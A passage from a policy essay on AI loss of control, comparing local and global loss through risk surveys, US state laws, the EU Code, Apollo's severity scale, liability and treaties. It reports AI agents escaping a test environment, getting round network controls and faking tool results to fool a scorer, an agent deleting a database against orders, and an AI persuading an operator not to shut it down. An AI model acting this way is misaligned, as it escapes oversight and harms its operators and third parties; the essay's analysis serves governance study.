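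Bostrom's partial answer is that people should rarely be confident that a risk is so small. Suppose a careful analysis puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake. If it does, the true risk might be 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. This is a good reason not to dismiss a risk because of one reassuring calculation, but someone still has to guess how likely a mistake is.

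Few of the people who worry about losing control of AI think the probability is tiny, so the objection does not apply to most of them.

### What AI researchers estimate

The most widely quoted figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In answer to one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

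*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of survey respondents saw at least a 10% chance that the overall outcome would be extremely bad if AI came to outperform people at every task.

The question about extinction set no deadline, but if the median researcher's 5% is spread evenly over a century, it comes to about 1 in 2,000 a year. If everyone dies, that is an expected loss of roughly 4 million lives a year. This is about 8,000 times the 500 lives in the first version of the example, so the comparison would hold even if the 5% estimate were far too high.

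The 5% is probably too high as an estimate of global loss of control, because the researchers were answering a broader question that included catastrophes people cause deliberately with AI and futures in which humanity is disempowered but alive. Even so, if only a hundredth of the 5% represented an uncontrollable AI that killed everyone, the expected loss would be about 40,000 lives a year.

Individual experts differ even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published estimates, including Yampolskiy's 99.9%, Yoshua Bengio's 20%, and a figure below 0.01% from Yann LeCun, another pioneer of modern AI. A chance of exactly 0.01% spread over a century would still mean an expected loss of 8,000 lives a year, though LeCun may have meant a much smaller number. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because some refer to extinction and others to any civilisation-scale disaster. They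 also rest on different assumptions about how AI will develop and how governments will respond.

How a question is worded and who answers it can change the results a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk a version of the extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had progressed rapidly in the more than two years since the researchers answered.

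Building AI and forecasting its effects on the world are also different skills. Kauk notes that superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records, differ from experts in the relevant fields by about a factor of ten on this question. Katja Grace, who has run the researchers' survey four times, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey's critics underrate its method, perhaps because her team described it too briefly in 2022. Even with better methods, which can measure researchers' beliefs more accurately, those beliefs about an unprecedented event could still be wrong.

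Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. When asked to choose the most likely cause from four options, the models picked loss of control over AI in 88% of their answers. These answers are not independent evidence, because the models were trained on human writing, probably including reports of these surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters. As Kauk says, the models' agreement may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people.

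The surveys show that the case for worrying does not rely on minute probabilities. They are a poor guide to the real probability, but a rough guess of 5% from hundreds of specialists is better grounded than an arbitrary figure of 1 in a trillion. To rank local loss first, someone would have to argue either that the specialists' estimate is hundreds or thousands of times too high, or that local losses could also kill billions of people.

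### Is human control always good?

The five premises assume that people are better off when they control AI. The philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned this in 2022. As Chin and colleagues summarise his view, self-control is usually good, but control over other people is not, as slavery shows. Nyholm's main concern was robots that look and behave like human beings. If such a robot was a person, or even just represented one, there would be something troubling about wanting complete control of it, yet leaving it uncontrolled might be dangerous. He advised against building humanlike robots without a very good reason.

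Vacek replied in 2023 that nobody should want complete control over AI. An AI that did nothing without detailed instructions would be of little use. People can reasonably want considerable but limited control, which is not always wrong even over other humans. Parents keep small children out of the road, and the head of a research project makes sure that the team does the work. Such control is acceptable because the role limits it. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class but may not order her to bully someone.

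Vacek's answer suits the present question better, since both local and global loss concern a limited kind of control. An operator only needs to be able to redirect, constrain or stop the system, and can still leave it alone most of the time. Nyholm's worry would become more pressing if some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own. Switching one off might then wrong it, so people would need a good reason, though an imminent danger to the public would surely be one. The worry would affect how people ought to use their control, but an AI that nobody could stop would be no less dangerous to them.

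Control can also be bad because of who has it. If a dictator loses control of an army of robots, his victims may be better off, especially if the robots stop working. Ranking global loss as more serious therefore means assuming that the people who keep control after a local loss will use it tolerably well. This is usually a fair assumption about a hosting company or an elected government, but not about everyone who might have control.

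### Did people ever have control to lose?

In *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward A. Lee (2021) writes that we are not losing control, because "we can't lose what we don't have". Lee, an engineer who has written software for some forty years, used to think that the things he designed were entirely the product of his own decisions. He now thinks that the available tools, languages and programs shaped them more than he did.

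Lee calls his former belief "digital creationism" and proposes an evolutionary account in its place. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain about the fishing boats of Brittany. Boatbuilders copy existing boats, and nobody copies one that has sunk, so in a sense the sea shapes their design. In the same way, Lee suggests, teenagers may have done more than engineers to shape Facebook. Technology changes its users, who then change the technology, and nobody directs the process. He also thinks it absurd to imagine the world's whole population collectively controlling anything. In a later chapter, *Are We In Control?*, Lee (2024) adds that bad results could follow even if every deliberate design decision was ethical.

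This is a reasonable account of how technology develops as a whole, but loss of control in Scherer's sense concerns particular systems. People can have plenty of control over a given AI without controlling where AI is heading. Nobody planned the history of computer networks, for example, but Hugging Face could cut off the agents that were attacking it.

Lee argues that keeping a person in the loop may achieve little if AI can influence what that person decides. He cites distorted elections and Pokémon GO, in which businesses pay to have creatures placed nearby to attract customers. An AI might persuade an operator that all is well, so that he never presses a working off switch. He would not really be in control, but an outside observer might not be able to tell.

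Lee does not think people should give up, because societies can nudge technology through incentives, penalties and public education, much as a gentle push will turn a supertanker if it lasts long enough. These nudges work through the people who build, sell and use a technology, so they would have little effect on an AI that no longer needed those people.

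## How law and policy treat each problem

Governments can regulate only people, so their rules about losing control of AI mostly apply to developers and operators. Intentionally or not, these rules tend to describe a local loss. Definitions of global loss appear mainly in scientific reports and diplomatic statements, which need not assign duties to anyone in particular.

### Whose control the official definitions mention

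The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, which include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

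The wording about the developer or user describes a local loss, though a slightly different one from Scherer's. A user may have no legal responsibility for a model, and the word "or" might mean that a model qualifies by evading its user even if the developer could still shut it down. The entry in the list of incidents doesn't specify who must have lost control. A court would probably interpret it in light of the other definition, but a developer that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that no loss of control occurred if somebody could still stop the model.

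New York has amended its 2025 *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* to match parts of California's SB 53. The amended Act and SB 53 share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amending bill also copies California's list of critical safety incidents. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

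In 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy assess how likely a loss of control is. Stix and colleagues quote its definition of loss of control, which lists seven alternatives. Four concern what human designers or operators instructed or intended, so the definition is mostly local, but it is also very broad. A chatbot that ignores one instruction meets it, because the chatbot "behaves contrary to its instruction", even if its owner can switch it off at once. Much of the definition describes misbehaviour, which may not involve any loss of control.

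The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". "Humans" could mean the developer's staff or everyone on Earth. Because of the word "or", losing the ability to direct a model reliably might count as loss of control even if people could still shut it down.

Read literally, the Code would cover a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its user had told it not to change anything. It would also cover OpenAI's Operator, which bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters intended this, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must be able to have a significant impact on the European market. They are probably right, but that requirement only settles how large the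 loss must be and leaves open whose loss of control counts.

Three expert texts describe a global loss more clearly. In 2025, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai signed a statement about AI that comes to operate outside of anyone's control. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 list of research priorities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* have similar wording. The report's 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which Stix and colleagues found ambiguous because a case with a very expensive path might or might not count. The 2026 edition explicitly includes such cases.

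The description that the United Nations' scientific panel gave in September 2026 leaves open which people have lost control.

| Text | Wording | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, on catastrophic risk | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Local |
| SB 53, on critical safety incidents | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Ambiguous |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same two phrases | Local in one, ambiguous in the other |
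| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming by human designers or operators", among other things | Mostly local, but includes cases with no loss |
| EU Code of Practice | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Ambiguous |
| UN scientific panel | In paraphrase, what people can no longer do | Ambiguous |
| Shanghai statement | "outside of anyone's control" | Global |
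| Singapore Consensus | "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control" | Global |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | "outside of anyone's control" | Global |

No law that carries fines uses a clearly global definition of loss of control. If a model escaped everyone's control, its frontier developer would still have duties in California, because the model would also have escaped the developer's control. But those duties would be the same if a hosting company could easily shut the model down.

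### Would developers have had to report the July attack?

The attack on Hugging Face was the best-documented local loss of 2026, so it is a good test of the American definitions. It probably wouldn't have counted as a loss of control in either state's list of critical safety incidents because, as far as anyone knows, the agents injured nobody. Theft of a model's weights also counts only if someone is hurt, and the damage was presumably far below the $1 billion threshold.

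The closest match is another entry in the list, for a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This entry doesn't require an injury, but the model must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and tests designed to bring out such behaviour are excluded. OpenAI's agents did get round its network controls, but a lawyer could argue that this was not deception, and that the tool results the agents faked were meant to fool an automatic scorer rather than the developer.

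California's legislators adopted an amendment that limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those "that actually result in harm", according to an analysis from the California Legislature. This spares officials many trivial reports, but they may also not hear about near misses that would help them prevent later accidents.

An earlier draft of the law would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control during a critical incident, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law does not require developers to include this in their published reports. The disclosure would have been useful because it would have given regulators almost exactly the information they need about local control.

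The reporting deadlines also differ. California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident. New York gives them 72 hours after they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the difference significant. Both states allow only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

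Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. If both laws had been in force and had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had to tell New York by about 23 July and California by about 4 August. A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped, because both deadlines are counted from when the developer finds out.

The reports would also go to people poorly placed to stop an agent quickly. New York's reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which may pass them to other government bodies. The reporting rules don't require the developer to warn the hosting company or website that could cut the agent off. The Act does require large developers to name three people to answer official inquiries, so if someone traced a stray agent to one of those developers, the office would at least know whom to call.

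The fines are also small. The New York State Legislature capped them at $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so a $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of that. Victims can't sue under the Act, but they keep any claims they have under other laws.

### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research instead grade events by severity and persistence. Their mildest grade, *deviation*, covers events that do some harm but are fairly easy to contain, such as the wiped database. The more severe grades are bounded loss of control, which people can contain, and strict loss of control, which they can't.

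A review of how 130 works used the term "loss of control" found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. Half of the cost figures came from published estimates for the same or a similar disaster, and the rest were the reviewers' own rough calculations. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in damage to critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

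They then placed each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100. If *D* is the cost in dollars, its position is

100 × log₁₀(*D*) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10^14).

A cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The border between deviation and bounded loss is $1.4 billion, which scores 62. It comes from a 2011 American government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, or $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation. The cheapest scenario cost $30 billion and scores about 71, so none of the twelve scenarios was a deviation. Eight were bounded losses and four were strict losses.

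Stix and colleagues infer from 12 scenarios that the term "loss of control" should not cover events below the border. The inference is weak because people who write detailed scenarios have an obvious reason to choose dramatic ones. Requiring a cost estimate may also have skewed the sample because extinction, as they admit, is unusually easy to price. The logarithmic scale can also mislead, since an event at 62 looks more than half as bad as one at 100 but costs about 390,000 times less.

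A more basic problem is that the paper uses the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on one diagonal line, so the graph can't show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but endless. The paper treats the two measures as roughly equivalent for these scenarios, but they wouldn't be equivalent for the junk-mail program that nobody could stop, which would cost little and be very persistent. Its low cost would make it a deviation, although deviations are supposed to be easy to contain.

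Even with better estimates, the scale would measure how bad a loss was and not who had lost control, as these cases show:

| Event | Who could still stop the AI | Apollo's grade |
|---|---|---|
| The July attack | OpenAI, once it knew | Deviation, if it cost less than $1.4 billion |
| A thief uses a stolen model to do $10 billion of damage | The thief | Bounded |
| An AI that nobody can stop for a year does $10 billion of damage | Nobody, within that year | Bounded |
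| A faulty AI weapon starts a war that kills everyone | Its operators, an hour too late | Strict |

The thief's model and the AI that nobody can stop have the same grade on Apollo's scale, but a government would handle them very differently. It would send the police after the thief. It might have to find every copy of the other AI or persuade foreign governments to help. An emergency office could use the scale to decide how much disruption a response was worth, but it would need Scherer's distinction between local and global loss of control to decide whom to contact.

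### Why compensation works better after a local loss

A lawsuit can only succeed if there is a victim who can sue, a defendant who can pay and a working court. After a local loss, all three usually exist. Hugging Face, for example, knows which company was running the agents and where to find it. Scherer considers courts the best institution for handling such cases, because litigation is good at uncovering what went wrong in a particular case. Courts also have long experience of dividing responsibility among several companies, as when a car has defective parts from two suppliers.

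He also describes what courts do badly. They can act only after somebody sues, and it may take years of inconsistent rulings before companies know which rules apply. Lawyers choose cases that pay well, so they might concentrate on self-driving cars even if other AI systems were more dangerous. A jury hears about the one investment an AI got wrong but not the many it got right, which could make a useful technology look worse than it is.

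These faults are tolerable when the losses are local and fairly small. If a court gets the first case wrong, a later court can do better. The law on AI could improve by trial and error, as it did for many earlier products, but only if people can still try again after each error.

After a global loss of control, damages would not stop the AI, and if it had killed everyone, there would be no court to award them. The threat of liability might still make developers careful beforehand, but for the worst disasters the threat is too small. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to build a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity. If we value that loss at $550 trillion, the top of Apollo's scale, the expected loss is $55 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so even if a court could collect everything, the company's expected cost would be only $100 million. It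 would have a financial reason to spend up to $100 million on removing the danger, although spending up to 550 times as much would be justified.

The company's owners would also die, which should worry them more than any lawsuit. But that prospect deters them only if they believe in the danger, and liability is supposed to work even on people who don't.

Scherer mentions compulsory insurance as an alternative. It could work quite well against local loss of control, because an insurer would have good reason to charge the delivery company less if its stop button had passed a test. But an insurer can't pay for the end of the world either, so it would have little reason to include that risk in the premium.

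### Scherer's certification scheme

Scherer proposes combining liability with checks before an AI goes on sale. His Artificial Intelligence Development Act would create an agency of AI specialists to certify systems as safe. The agency could not ban an uncertified system, but its decision would change what an injured person had to prove.

| Status of the system | What the victim must prove | Who pays |
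|---|---|---|
| Certified | Negligence in designing, making or operating it | The negligent company, or a public fund if all the companies involved are insolvent |
| Uncertified | Only that the system caused the harm | Any company in the chain, for the full amount |
| In testing that follows the agency's rules | Presumably negligence, because strict liability does not apply | Presumably the negligent company |

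A company that paid the full damages for harm caused by an uncertified system could then sue the others responsible for their share. This would give every distributor and operator a reason to scrutinize an uncertified system before handling it.

An applicant would have to hand over the complete source code and all test results, and the agency would then run its own tests. The published standards would cover the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals, and "mechanisms for ensuring human control". The agency could limit a certification to certain settings. After any successful negligence claim over a certified design, the agency would have to publish a report like those American investigators produce after air accidents.

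The scheme works well for ordinary local losses of control. Before anyone bought the delivery company's planner, an inspector could find that it keeps running on drivers' phones when staff cut its connection. If the software firm skipped certification, a pedestrian hit by a misdirected truck could recover full damages from either the firm or the delivery company, without working out which was careless.

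One difficulty is that a certificate covers a particular version of a system. Scherer would have the court find when somebody changed the system. Companies involved before the change would have limited liability, and those involved after it would have strict liability. This would work for a product that changes once a year, but it would be much harder for an agent that rewrites its own notes every day, because the court would have to decide which of hundreds of small changes took it outside the certificate. Scherer also proposes a faster procedure for new versions, which would help with planned updates.

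Another difficulty is that most of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing. Scherer would exempt testing from strict liability if it took place in a closed environment under the agency's rules, which might forbid networked computers altogether. OpenAI thought it had closed its environment, but the agents got out. If it had followed the agency's rules and they had still got out, Hugging Face would presumably have had to prove negligence. Victims would therefore have the least protection at the stage where developers have recently lost control most visibly. A better rule would keep strict liability for any harm outside the test environment, even if the developer had followed the rules. This would not add liability for developers whose tests stayed closed.

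The scheme is much less suited to preventing a global loss. A company could decline to apply for a certificate, and the only penalty would be greater liability, which fails as a remedy for a global loss. Scherer chose not to let the agency ban products because he feared this would stifle innovation. But he accepts that if AI does pose a catastrophic risk, something like the American system for approving drugs, in which companies can't sell a drug without permission, "might be necessary".

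That concession is right, but approval before sale would come too late, because an AI could escape everyone's control while its developer was still testing it. Developers would need a licence before the dangerous stage of training or testing, just as drug companies need permission before they try a new drug on people. The government would then need a way to tell which models were dangerous enough to require one. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would be one possible test, though a crude one, since it measures how much computing went into a model and not what the model can do.

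California and New York require large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and to send the state summaries of certain risk assessments. Neither state has adopted certification. Their rules are closer to what Scherer calls "sunshine laws", under which companies would disclose how their systems work and rely on the public to notice problems, although both states require far less disclosure than he had in mind.

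### Planning for an emergency

In the first hours of an emergency, nobody may know whether a loss of control is local or global. Hugging Face did not know for a week whose agents had attacked it. An emergency plan therefore has to work before anyone has classified the event.

RAND's 2025 report on emergency preparedness, by Somani and colleagues, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" (as quoted by Stix and colleagues), with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The definition doesn't specify whose oversight must fail. This is an advantage in an emergency plan because responders can begin without first working out who is responsible, though it would be a fault in a statute that imposed fines.

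A plan for a local loss of control can be quite simple. Someone has to identify the people who can stop the system, give them the evidence and make sure they act. The plan might consist mostly of night-time phone numbers for cloud companies and developers. In a global loss, there is no such person to call, so the plan must prepare a coalition that could act in time. If it produces one, the loss is not global by the coalition standard. Such preparation can therefore prevent some global losses without making any AI safer.

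Stix and colleagues recommend broad emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect, as one of several precautions. They expect society to reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and ability to cause a disaster once something triggers it. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Solving the alignment problem would therefore not be enough, because even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction if a file were corrupted.

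The paper concludes that people would have to keep this state in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring and limits on where developers and customers use AI. For example, before putting an AI in charge of part of a power grid, operators should check whether one failure could spread to other connected systems. The argument is theoretical, and the paper gives no numbers to support its claim that society is very likely to face such a threat eventually. But its point about malfunctions is sound, and is a reason to have emergency plans even for systems that their makers have good grounds to trust.

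### The channel between the United States and China

A country can deal with most local losses under its own law, even if the victim has to sue a foreign company, but it may have to rely on other countries to prevent a global loss. Stix and colleagues point out that one country could cause a strict loss that affected all the others equally, which gives every government a selfish reason to care about its rivals' safety rules. Scherer writes that companies might move their AI work abroad if the rules at home became too intrusive.

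In 2016, Matthew Scherer thought the prospects for an AI treaty were remote unless countries first had their own regulatory systems or there was a strong consensus that AI posed a global catastrophic risk. He cited the failure of world trade talks and of the Copenhagen climate conference. The first condition is now partly met, at least in Europe and some American states. There is still no strong consensus about the risk, although far more experts and politicians take it seriously than in 2016.

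In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a wider dialogue on very advanced AI. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

This could shorten the kind of doubt about China's role that delayed the players in RAND's exercises by a week. With a working channel, Beijing could say within hours that it was not responsible and perhaps that it was under attack too. Washington might not believe it, because a government that had launched the attack would say the same. Technical evidence, such as records of the same agents breaking into Chinese systems, would be more convincing. Each side would need to decide beforehand which records it would share, because it is unlikely to decide that well during a crisis.

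A communication channel doesn't oblige either government to shut anything down, and it links only two of the countries where an AI might be running. It is best seen as a way to help a coalition form faster. That is a modest gain, but if an AI were spreading quickly, a few days might make the difference in whether a coalition could still stop it.

### Do governments already have a duty to act?

Negotiating a treaty could take many years, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires governments to regulate AI because of the danger of human extinction. They rely on the *precautionary principle*, best known from environmental law. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty is not a good reason to postpone preventive measures when an activity might do serious and irreversible harm.

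They argue that the principle has become a general principle of international law, so it binds even states that have never signed a treaty on AI. They then combine it with the human right to life, which can require a state to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that each state must regulate AI now, because AI might kill everyone and uncertainty doesn't justify waiting. Their argument assumes only that the risk is more than zero. They accept that there is no scientific consensus on how likely extinction is, and that most experts who warn of it don't claim it is probable.

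Unlike liability, this duty suits global loss because it applies before any harm has occurred. In principle, a citizen or another state could complain about a government's inaction while there was still time to act.

The weakest step is the claim about international law. Druzin and colleagues say that the precise legal scope of the precautionary principle is still debated, and a government that didn't want to regulate AI would dispute it. The premise that the risk is more than zero is also too easy to satisfy, since the same could be said of many technologies that nobody wants to restrict. The argument is stronger if it rests on the kind of estimates that AI researchers give, which are far above zero.

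A government could also invoke precaution against slowing AI down, arguing that a slowdown would delay new medicines or leave the most dangerous systems in the hands of a less careful rival. The best answer is that a delay, unlike extinction, can usually be reversed. This is a good answer to the point about medicines, except for the people who would die waiting for them. It is a weaker answer to the point about rivals, because a rival's loss of control would be irreversible too. The case for a duty is therefore much stronger if the duty binds all the leading AI countries at once.

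Druzin and colleagues complained that existing rules dealt only with narrower problems such as privacy and consumer safety. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the first binding treaty in the field, does not specifically address extinction, and in the same year California's governor vetoed a bill meant to address catastrophic risks. Their complaint is now partly out of date, because California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and the EU's Code of Practice both explicitly mention loss of control.

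But these newer rules also show that a general duty to regulate might achieve little. A government could claim to have fulfilled it by passing a law like California's, which requires certain disasters to be reported to officials within 15 days but gives nobody a new way to stop an AI. To make a difference to global loss of control, the duty would have to be more specific. For instance, it might require each government to be able to shut down any large data centre on its territory within a fixed number of hours, and to let other governments check this.
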